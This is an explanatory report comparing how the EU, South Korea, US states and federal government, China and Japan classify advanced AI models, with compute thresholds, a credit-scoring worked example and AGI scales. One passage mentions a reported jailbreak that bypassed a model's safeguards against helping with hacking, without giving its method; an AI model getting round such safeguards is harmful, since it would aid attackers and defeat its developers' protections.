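# How countries classify advanced AI differently, and the risk to relations between them

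## What it means to classify an AI system

To classify an AI system, in the legal sense, is to place it in a category that carries duties, bans or rights. Governments sort AI systems by their purpose, the computing power used to build them, their capabilities, and the danger they might pose to national security. The categories differ between countries, but companies sell the same systems nearly everywhere at once, so a single product can have several incompatible legal statuses at the same time. These differences cost companies money and have already caused disputes between governments, though it is much less certain whether they could contribute to anything worse.

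Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose language model from the American company Anthropic, was in three such positions in June 2026. Almost no AI-specific law applied to it in Japan. According to *Japan's AI Governance* (Tanabe, 2025), the country's AI Act, in full effect since September 2025, imposes no specific obligations or penalties on the use of AI. The government guidelines under the Act are voluntary, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

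The European Union has a much heavier class for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, attack them on purpose to find weaknesses, report serious incidents to the European Commission and guard them against theft; The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the duties. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counted an Anthropic model of the older Claude 4 generation in this class, and it is hard to see how the stronger Fable 5 could fall outside it. (The Commission could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026.)

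Then, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department made the model a controlled export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or its more restricted sibling Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not identify foreign users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Commerce let some trusted American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June.

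For those eighteen days, access for everyone depended on the strictest classification. Users in Tokyo lost Fable 5 along with users in Paris and Chicago, even though the Japanese government had no objection to it.

All this matters more because such models are widely used and powerful. When the order came, Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and in April it had announced that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. By December 2026, both models have stronger successors, and OpenAI has released a rival, GPT-6 Astra, with a warning about the model's hacking ability. Developers in many countries also use Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

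### What a legal class does

How an AI system is classified matters because legal consequences depend on it, such as a duty to test, a ban on sale, a right to contest a decision, or liability for damage. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field's vocabulary, notes that definitions in a statute set both the scope of the law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. The legal meaning of "frontier AI" therefore affects who has to do what. In many countries, judges read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind.

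Countries also differ in how a system enters a class. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once it becomes clear that the model will, and may submit arguments against the label (European Commission, *Article 52*). A developer can therefore work out beforehand whether its model will meet the threshold. In the American order of June, the Commerce Department named two products in a private letter and gave no threshold, so other developers could not tell whether their own models came close. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could fix this by publishing a control with technical parameters.

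A developer can also take on new obligations in getting its system removed from a class. To have the American controls lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in advance, work with the government on standards and release procedures for future models, and report malicious activity at once. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) reports these terms, from the Commerce Secretary's letter, in its weekly bulletin on trade measures. The licence requirement ended, but Anthropic still had new commitments that no published rule had required.

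Every class also uses an observable feature as a proxy for what worries lawmakers, and that proxy can fail. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, which ordinary chips soon exceeded. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries.

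### Four questions

Nearly all AI rules classify a system by one of four criteria: what it is used for, how capable it is, whether it is a security matter, or whether it is a thing or a person.

A lawmaker who classifies AI by its use gives little weight to how capable the software is. A simple program that ranks job applicants can face stricter rules than a far more capable one that suggests recipes, because the harm depends on where the software is used. This approach works well for software with one purpose but badly for a model like Fable 5, which will do either task depending on what the customer types. That is largely why lawmakers now also consider capability.

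Capability is hard to measure, and regulators have two imperfect ways of doing it. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need just under twelve days. Compute is useful to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training ends and an auditor can check the figure against the number of chips used and the hours they ran. But a better training method produces a more capable model with the same compute. The European Commission does not rely on compute alone, and states in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or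 use of tools can be decisive in putting it in the systemic-risk class.

The other instrument is the capability test. Examiners give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it, and record how often it succeeds. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document released with the model, Anthropic report that it substantially outperforms another of their models, Claude Opus 5, on almost all the cyber tests they publish. Such results are closer to what a regulator wants to know than a count of operations is. They also depend on which version of the model the examiners test. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration ENISA received, though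 versions with different safeguards can produce different results.

The same difficulty seems to have been central to the June order. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and replied that it had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The same evidence therefore supported two classifications, depending on whether one judged the model by what it could do with its safeguards bypassed or by how much it added to what was already available. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government did not publish its order or its reasons at the time.

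Whether an AI system is a security risk depends as much on who might obtain it as on the system itself. The US Commerce Department relied partly on a rule against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to respond by requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world. An essay for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, goes further, arguing that because the order sorted people by nationality, it shut out a French engineer defending critical infrastructure and did nothing about an American criminal.

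Governments that agree a model is a security matter can still disagree about what counts as exporting it. A company can hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or it can keep them at home and answer customers' requests over the internet, usually through an API, which lets one program call another. The US Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. It later decided that foreigners' remote use of Fable 5 needed a licence, while a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still pending in Congress. By contrast, the controls China proposed in October 2026 on 23 AI technologies cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exclude access through APIs, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI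 from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners may go on using the online service of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but that the company had to register before releasing its models openly and licensing them overseas.

The remaining question is whether an AI system is a thing or a person. The other three questions rest on the assumption that it is a thing, with an owner or maker who carries the duties and pays the fines. A legal person, such as a company, can itself hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. If one country made an AI system a legal person and its neighbour did not, their courts could disagree about who had signed a contract or who owed damages. Legal status would not settle whether the system's interests count for their own sake, which is a separate question of moral status.

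### Reach and recognition

These differences affect other countries because AI laws often have extraterritorial reach, meaning that one state's law applies to people or firms outside its territory. Such reach is common in AI law because a model trained in California can serve customers in Lisbon. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's annotated text shows. The Commission reads the commitments in the EU's code of practice fairly broadly. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that in the spring, when Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in Europe, the Commission's spokesman argued that a company that had signed the code must still assess the risks of a service it may or may not offer there.

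Governments sometimes object when foreign regulators extend their reach across borders. On 19 August 2026, China's justice ministry ruled that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in its investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre. The case was about subsidies, not AI, but a European regulator who wanted records from a Chinese AI developer would be making a similar demand.

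The usual remedy is mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's classification or test result as its own, so that a firm is assessed once instead of several times. States are some way from doing this for frontier AI. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before it went on sale, but Washington still restricted it soon afterwards. ENISA wanted to examine Mythos for itself, and waited five months from Anthropic's first announcement to do so.

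States can also withdraw recognition. In August 2026 China suspended the periodic factory inspections that American certification bodies carry out under its compulsory product-certification scheme. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for the study of trade controls, lists the suspension among China's countermeasures to American restrictions on Chinese goods. The listed grievances include no complaint about the inspections themselves.

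### Why states choose differently

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the main AI policy objectives of the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers" as broadly the same. Their differences have more to do with habit, interest and fear.

Legal tradition accounts for some of these differences. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) contrasts the EU's top-down classification by risk with the American preference for markets and existing agencies. It places China between the two, describing its approach as centralised in appearance but reliant on local experiments. Japan regulates lightly partly because its officials need to put less into law. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft Japan's business guidelines, told Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy* that Japanese companies often follow government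 directions that have no legal force, and that starting with binding law would deter them from innovating. If she is right, Japan's voluntary guidelines and the EU's binding duties differ less in practice than their legal status suggests.

Commercial interests also influence how countries treat AI, since a country with leading AI firms has sales to protect and one without them may want to develop its own. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, by researchers at the University of Turku, finds that American policy on liability and copyright is close to what the technology sector prefers. Japan worries about using too little AI. In a government survey, only 23.7% of its companies planned to use it proactively, compared with 39.2% in the United States and 48.5% in China. In France, the shock of June led politicians to call for faster support for Mistral, a domestic model developer.

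Threat perception is harder to document, because governments keep the evidence to themselves and may have other motives. In the Fable 5 case, President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with the firm than with foreign users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes similar speculation, since the Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Neither source proves this, but a foreign government interpreting such an order cannot be sure whether it reflects a judgement about a model or a domestic feud.

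Beliefs about the technology also affect how governments classify it. A government that expects superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at nearly every mental task, within a few years will want rules that another government finds far-fetched. The choice of definition can influence these beliefs. The Institute for Law & AI cites work by Murdick and others in which the definition of AI research affected the measures analysts use to judge which country is ahead. Two governments could therefore look at much the same laboratories and disagree about who leads.

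### Three levels of trouble

When countries' classifications clash, the damage can be limited to costs for firms, or it can grow into disputes between governments or a danger of conflict. Each of these needs separate evidence, and even high costs for firms do not amount to a danger of conflict.

The harm to firms is the best documented. European companies lost access to a tool they had been paying for. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to consider whether they now needed internal controls on the nationality of people using their AI tools. One American customer with staff in Canada went to court to have the order set aside.

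A dispute between governments begins when one state officially objects to another's classification, asks for an exemption or retaliates. The first two happened in June 2026. A European Commission spokesman told Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, treated the classification as a judgement on Europe, writing in a post that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Britain asked the White House for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web (2026).

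A clash of classifications creates a danger of conflict when it makes the use of force, or preparation for it, more likely. For example, a government might regard a rival's new model as a weapon while the rival regards it as office software, so that ordinary product development looks like arming. The Fable 5 episode came nowhere near this. The former French prime minister Gabriel Attal did declare that "the AI wars have started", but the quarrel was among allies, over access to a commercial product, and it ended within three weeks. A similar order would be harder to manage in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, which trust each other less.

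## Where the main jurisdictions draw their lines

The European Union and South Korea classify AI in two ways, by how people use a system and by how much computing power it took to train the underlying model. California and New York classify it mainly by computing power. The US federal government has a secret test of hacking ability. China's binding rules depend largely on a service's audience, and Japan has almost no legal categories for AI.

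### The European Union

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, requires openness about some others, and leaves the rest almost alone. An annex lists most high-risk uses of stand-alone software, in areas including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Its entries can be narrow. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk but software that detects financial fraud is not, though a bank might run both on the same customer's records.

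A system on the list is not always classified as high-risk. The exceptions in *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, include systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, or only prepare an assessment. None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people.

A company can already know that its product is high-risk, but the duties for this class have not started yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. AI inside products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards and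 the national bodies that should check compliance were late, according to the opening recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The second set of classes covers general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not change its thresholds. The lower threshold is 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, which is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters (the learned numbers inside it), according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, so a weather model that can't do this is excluded even if it took 10^24 operations to train.

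The upper class is for models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria for this decision, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute.

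Strictly, a model belongs to the class because of its capabilities, and exceeding 10^25 is evidence that it has them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the class changes as the technology advances. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the trade site PPC Land (2025) hosts in full, confirm that the Commission does not intend a fixed level of capability.

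Under the guidelines, developers must also generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. If a developer generates a hundred private samples of synthetic data and keeps the best ten for training, the compute used to generate all hundred counts. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger "parent" model, and the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the small model's total. A developer could therefore use far more than 10^25 operations to train the parent and produce a capable smaller model below the threshold, although the Commission could then designate it.

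Developers must estimate training compute before the main training run begins, but the estimate need only be accurate to within 30%. If it exceeds the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Developers who contest the systemic-risk label when they notify bear the burden of proof. Their most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which they can support with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission will consider those scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

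In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risk, so a developer cannot cite them to contest the classification and may only use them to meet its duties. Those duties still apply after the developer files an objection. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it shares a draft of the decision, and the developer can reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider and must give new reasons.

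The Omnibus treats safeguards differently in its new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has no adequate safeguards against them. The same Act therefore classifies AI with its safeguards in one case and without them in another. Whether to count safeguards was also at issue in the American order against Fable 5.

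The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but not rewrite. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the Commission has been slow to act. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and put off work on the designation criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

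Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Most of them cannot be among the most advanced in any ordinary sense. If the threshold stays the same, second-tier developers could end up routinely using the objection procedure, which the Act reserves for exceptional cases.

The Commission can now enforce these rules by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for testing, ordering changes, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

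### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has one class for uses and another for powerful models. The law firm Cooley describes both. The class for uses, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as healthcare, energy, transport and hiring. The business decides before launch whether its product qualifies, and can ask the science ministry for a ruling. If the product qualifies, the business must explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, keep a person able to intervene, draw up a plan to protect users and document what it has done.

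The other class is "high-performance" AI. In its notice on the law's enforcement decree, the ministry set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) describes the test as a combination of compute, capability and effect on society, with 10^26 as a reference point. On that reading, a model could pass the compute threshold and still fall outside the class.

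The Korean law applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users in Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a local agent. A company can qualify as large by having more than a million daily users there. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any fines. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least several hundred times higher.

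### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so the binding thresholds are in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish basic information about them on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

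New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, about 72 hours according to GCSP. California requires developers to report events including the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control over the model.

California has no equivalent to the EU's objection procedure, and no official has to decide how capable a model is. This makes it easy to predict which models will fall into the class. However, a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations cannot contest the classification, even if the model turns out to be mediocre. A developer that builds an excellent model with less compute has no duties under the law.

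It is unclear how long the state laws will last. In December 2025, the Trump administration issued an order on federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* presents the federal order of June 2026 as building on it. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is a possible replacement for the state laws. According to GCSP, it would define the most powerful systems by a compute threshold comparable to South Korea's.

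The June order sets its threshold by how good AI models are at cyber operations, not by compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring that ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

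Participation is voluntary for the developer. It can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5, but it did so under export-control powers. The order had left departments' existing powers unchanged.

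A developer cannot work out from public documents whether its model is covered, and it may never see how the government decided. The order provides for officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that participating developers have limited ability to challenge a determination because the record is classified and no standard is defined. The consequences are voluntary for now, but these limits would matter much more if Congress or another agency later attached duties to the same label.

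### China and Japan

China's nearest equivalent to a frontier class is in the AI safety framework of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. GCSP reports, without citing a clause, that the framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 operations. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not itself illegal. Version 2.0, from September 2025, grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, so compute could be at most one part of the assessment.

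China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. No compute threshold applies, so a modest chatbot with a large audience can need a filing even though a much more powerful model that is never released to the public does not.

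Japan's AI Act imposes no specific duties, whether a model has used 10^25 operations or 10^27. Companies there still have to follow the ordinary law on matters such as lending, personal data and product safety.

### The lines side by side

| Regime | What it measures | Threshold | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Intended use | A place on the Act's lists, with exceptions | The developer first, then national authorities | Risk management, data quality, documentation and logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
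| EU, systemic-risk models | Capability, with compute as a presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | The Commission, after the developer notifies it | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with large fines |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Use and effect on people | A place in a critical sector | The business, or the ministry on request | Explanation, human oversight and user protection |
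| South Korea, high-performance AI | Compute, apparently with capability and social effect | At least 10^26 FLOP | The science ministry | Risk management and reports to the ministry |
| California, SB 53 | Compute and revenue | More than 10^26 FLOP; $500 million for the heaviest duties | The developer applies the statute | Published safety information and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | The developer applies the statute | Incident reports within about 72 hours |
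| US executive order of June 2026 | Hacking ability | Classified | The NSA Director | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compute | Comparable to 10^26 FLOP | Not in force | None yet |
| China, TC260 framework | Use, intelligence and scale | A tier near 10^26 FLOP, by GCSP's account | No binding decision | Guidance that favours testing before release |
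| China, generative services | Public availability and influence | Ability to sway opinion or mobilise people | The Cyberspace Administration | Security assessment and filing |
| Japan | No AI-specific class | None | Nobody | Voluntary guidelines |

### One model as a credit-scoring product

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text. The Commission's guidelines offer a simple estimate for large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token:

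C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The result is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

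This is almost five times the EU threshold and just under half the Korean and Californian one. The 30% margin gives a range of about 3.4 to 6.2 × 10^25, which is entirely between the two thresholds.

The guidelines also allow a developer to estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the guidelines' figures for a common Nvidia chip, the H100 (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, with 50% achieved), ten thousand chips would need about 112 days to train this model.

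Design choices can change which laws apply. If the developer trained the same model on 42 trillion tokens, the training compute would just pass 10^26 and the model would come within the Californian law. If it instead built a model of the same total size that used only a tenth of its parameters on each token, the compute would fall to about 4.8 × 10^24, below even the EU line, though the model might not be any less dangerous.

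Suppose a software company adapts the dense model to score loan applicants and sells the product to banks in Frankfurt, Seoul, Los Angeles, Shanghai and Tokyo.

In Frankfurt both sets of EU classes apply. The original developer must notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties, unless it can show that the model is not among the most advanced. By December 2026 the developer might have a fair case on benchmark scores, although the model's compute is almost five times the threshold, which would count against it. Under the guidelines, the software company would generally take over those duties only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original compute, which here means more than 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of loan records would take about 2.4 × 10^21, several thousand times less than that.

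The scoring product itself is high-risk. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems put credit scoring of individuals in this class whatever else the system does. The exceptions for minor tasks do not apply, because scoring an applicant's finances involves profiling. From December 2027 the software company will need risk management, controls on its data, technical documentation and logs. It would have none of these duties if it sold a fraud detector built on the same model. The original developer's duties would be the same in either case.

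In South Korea the model is below the high-performance threshold, so its size triggers no duties, but its use does. The Korean Act's definition of high-impact AI includes both loan screening and hiring, so applicants can expect a meaningful explanation of the result, and a person must be able to intervene. These duties already apply, more than a year and a half before the equivalent European ones, though the ministry's grace period postpones the fines.

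In Los Angeles, SB 53 does not apply because 4.8 × 10^25 is too little compute, and it would not cover credit scoring as such anyway. A lender still has to give a rejected applicant specific reasons under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes no exception for AI. The June order could cover the underlying model if the NSA found it good enough at hacking. The model's use in banking would not affect that decision.

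In Shanghai, the product is probably outside the rules on public generative services if the bank's staff use it internally and it produces only a score. If it also chats with applicants, those rules probably apply, and the provider may need a security assessment and a filing. In both cases, China's data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them, and a right to refuse decisions made by a machine alone. In Tokyo, the product has no AI-specific class, and the bank follows the voluntary guidelines and the general law.

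The regimes differ much more in how they regulate the model than in how they regulate its use in lending. EU and South Korean law both treat credit scoring as a sensitive use, and US and Chinese law protect loan applicants through older or more general rules. The EU imposes the heaviest duties on the model itself, while the compute thresholds elsewhere impose none on it.

### Are the thresholds converging?

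In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a report proposing a global compact on extreme AI risks. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, told the launch meeting that countries "can agree" on 10^26 to 10^27 operations as the threshold for high-risk models, according to the ICT4Peace Foundation. Waslekar was proposing what states could do, but GCSP claims that they are already converging, writing that "a rough consensus is forming around compute". It describes the same range as a workable reference when combined with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. ICT4Peace and GCSP co-hosted the launch, so neither account is independent of the report.

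The main jurisdictions partly agree on where to draw the line. South Korea, California and New York all set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the draft US federal bill would probably do the same. China's threshold may be close, if GCSP is right about the TC260 tier. Agreement on even a rough figure between these different political systems would make negotiation easier.

But they agree only on the bottom of the band, 10^26. No regime in the table uses the top, 10^27, which is ten times higher. The choice between the two matters because a treaty with its line at 10^27 would leave out models that already fall within the Korean and Californian classes.

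The shared figure is also weaker evidence of common judgement than it looks. GCSP describes the national measures as "emerging independently", but 10^26 was already the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's statute also repeats that order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Later lawmakers may well have had good reasons to keep the number, but borrowing it does not show that each government independently concluded that danger begins there.

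The largest exception is the EU, whose threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the bottom of the band and whose fines are the largest in the table. The Commission could remove much of the difference by raising its presumption threshold to 10^26, and has been reviewing it. Until it does, the compute-based laws differ most on models between 10^25 and 10^26, including the one in the example.

Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that a compact does not need identical national laws. The executive summary of the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) rejects full harmonisation and calls for frameworks that can align their risk classifications and exchange information. The EU's lower threshold is not much of an obstacle to this, because every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. The EU could keep its own duties for the smaller models and apply the compact's duties to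 the larger ones.

The American executive order is harder to fit into a compact because it covers models based on their performance in a classified hacking test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be covered, while one trained with 5 × 10^26 might not be. Japan has no class for such models and would have to create one, and China would have to turn its guidance into a commitment that other countries could rely on. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a compact would depend more on these changes than on the EU changing its threshold.

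Jurisdictions that set the same threshold do not yet mean the same thing by it. The EU counts discarded synthetic data toward the threshold and leaves out the parent model in distillation, and another regulator could reasonably do the opposite. South Korea appears to add capability and social effect to the test, while California considers the developer's revenue. The duties also range from publishing a document to reporting to a ministry. So far, these governments roughly agree on how large a model must be before it deserves special attention, but they agree much less on what that attention should involve.

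## Defining stages of AI, and the 2026 dispute over a name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are stages, or steps on an ordered scale of AI development. People usually use these terms to describe how close a model has come to human ability, which training compute does not measure. Researchers have proposed several scales, and two members of the US Congress want to criminalize AI at one of the stages. None of the laws in the previous section bases duties on a stage.

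In September 2026 the Trump administration caused confusion by adopting "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. Until then, it had been the usual name for the highest stage.

### Three scales

*Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023) describes the most familiar scale, which has three stages. Glenn wrote the paper for the EU's research planners on behalf of the Millennium Project, a group that studies the future. Narrow AI has a single purpose, such as playing chess or preparing tax returns. General AI can solve new problems much as a person can, pursuing goals that people give it, and can keep rewriting its own code to become more intelligent. Super AI sets its own goals and strategies, "independent of human awareness or understanding".

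The last step therefore depends on who chooses the goals. A system that outperformed every living scientist but worked only on problems people gave it would still be general AI on this scale. Glenn acknowledges a grey area in the first step, between narrow and general AI, and places ChatGPT and Gato there. Both had too many uses to be narrow, but neither was general. Gato, a DeepMind system, could perform 604 different tasks.

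Glenn also points out that many narrow programs already outperform people, such as at chess and predicting the shapes of proteins. These programs don't fit well on a single scale. *Levels of AGI* (November 2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with this by using a grid of performance and generality, so each performance level has a narrow version and a general one. Level 1, "emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Level 2 is at least as good as the median skilled adult, Level 3 reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, Level 4 reaches the 99th, and Level 5 outperforms everyone.

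In 2023 the Google DeepMind team put AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at Level 5 in the narrow column. ChatGPT was at Level 1 in the general column, and the levels above it, up to superintelligence at Level 5, were empty. The team graded autonomy separately, so a system could be superintelligent on this grid while doing only what people told it to do.

A system reaches a given general level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The paper did not settle which tasks count or how many make up "most", so two examiners could agree on every test result and still put a model at different levels.

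Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed a more exact measure in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they borrowed a theory of human intelligence that psychologists had built up from decades of test results, and divided cognition into ten domains:

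- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10%, and a model's AGI score is the total, so a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

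The same total can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model scores seven out of ten in every domain, while another scores ten in seven domains and zero in the other three. Both have a total of 70%. A law with a 70% threshold would treat them alike, but a law that required at least five points in every domain would cover only the first. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model with a high total but no long-term memory would have something like amnesia. Their scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can't show how far a model exceeds that level.

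### One model, five answers

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient example because Hendrycks and colleagues scored it themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the newest would probably score higher on any scale where GPT-5 isn't already at the top.

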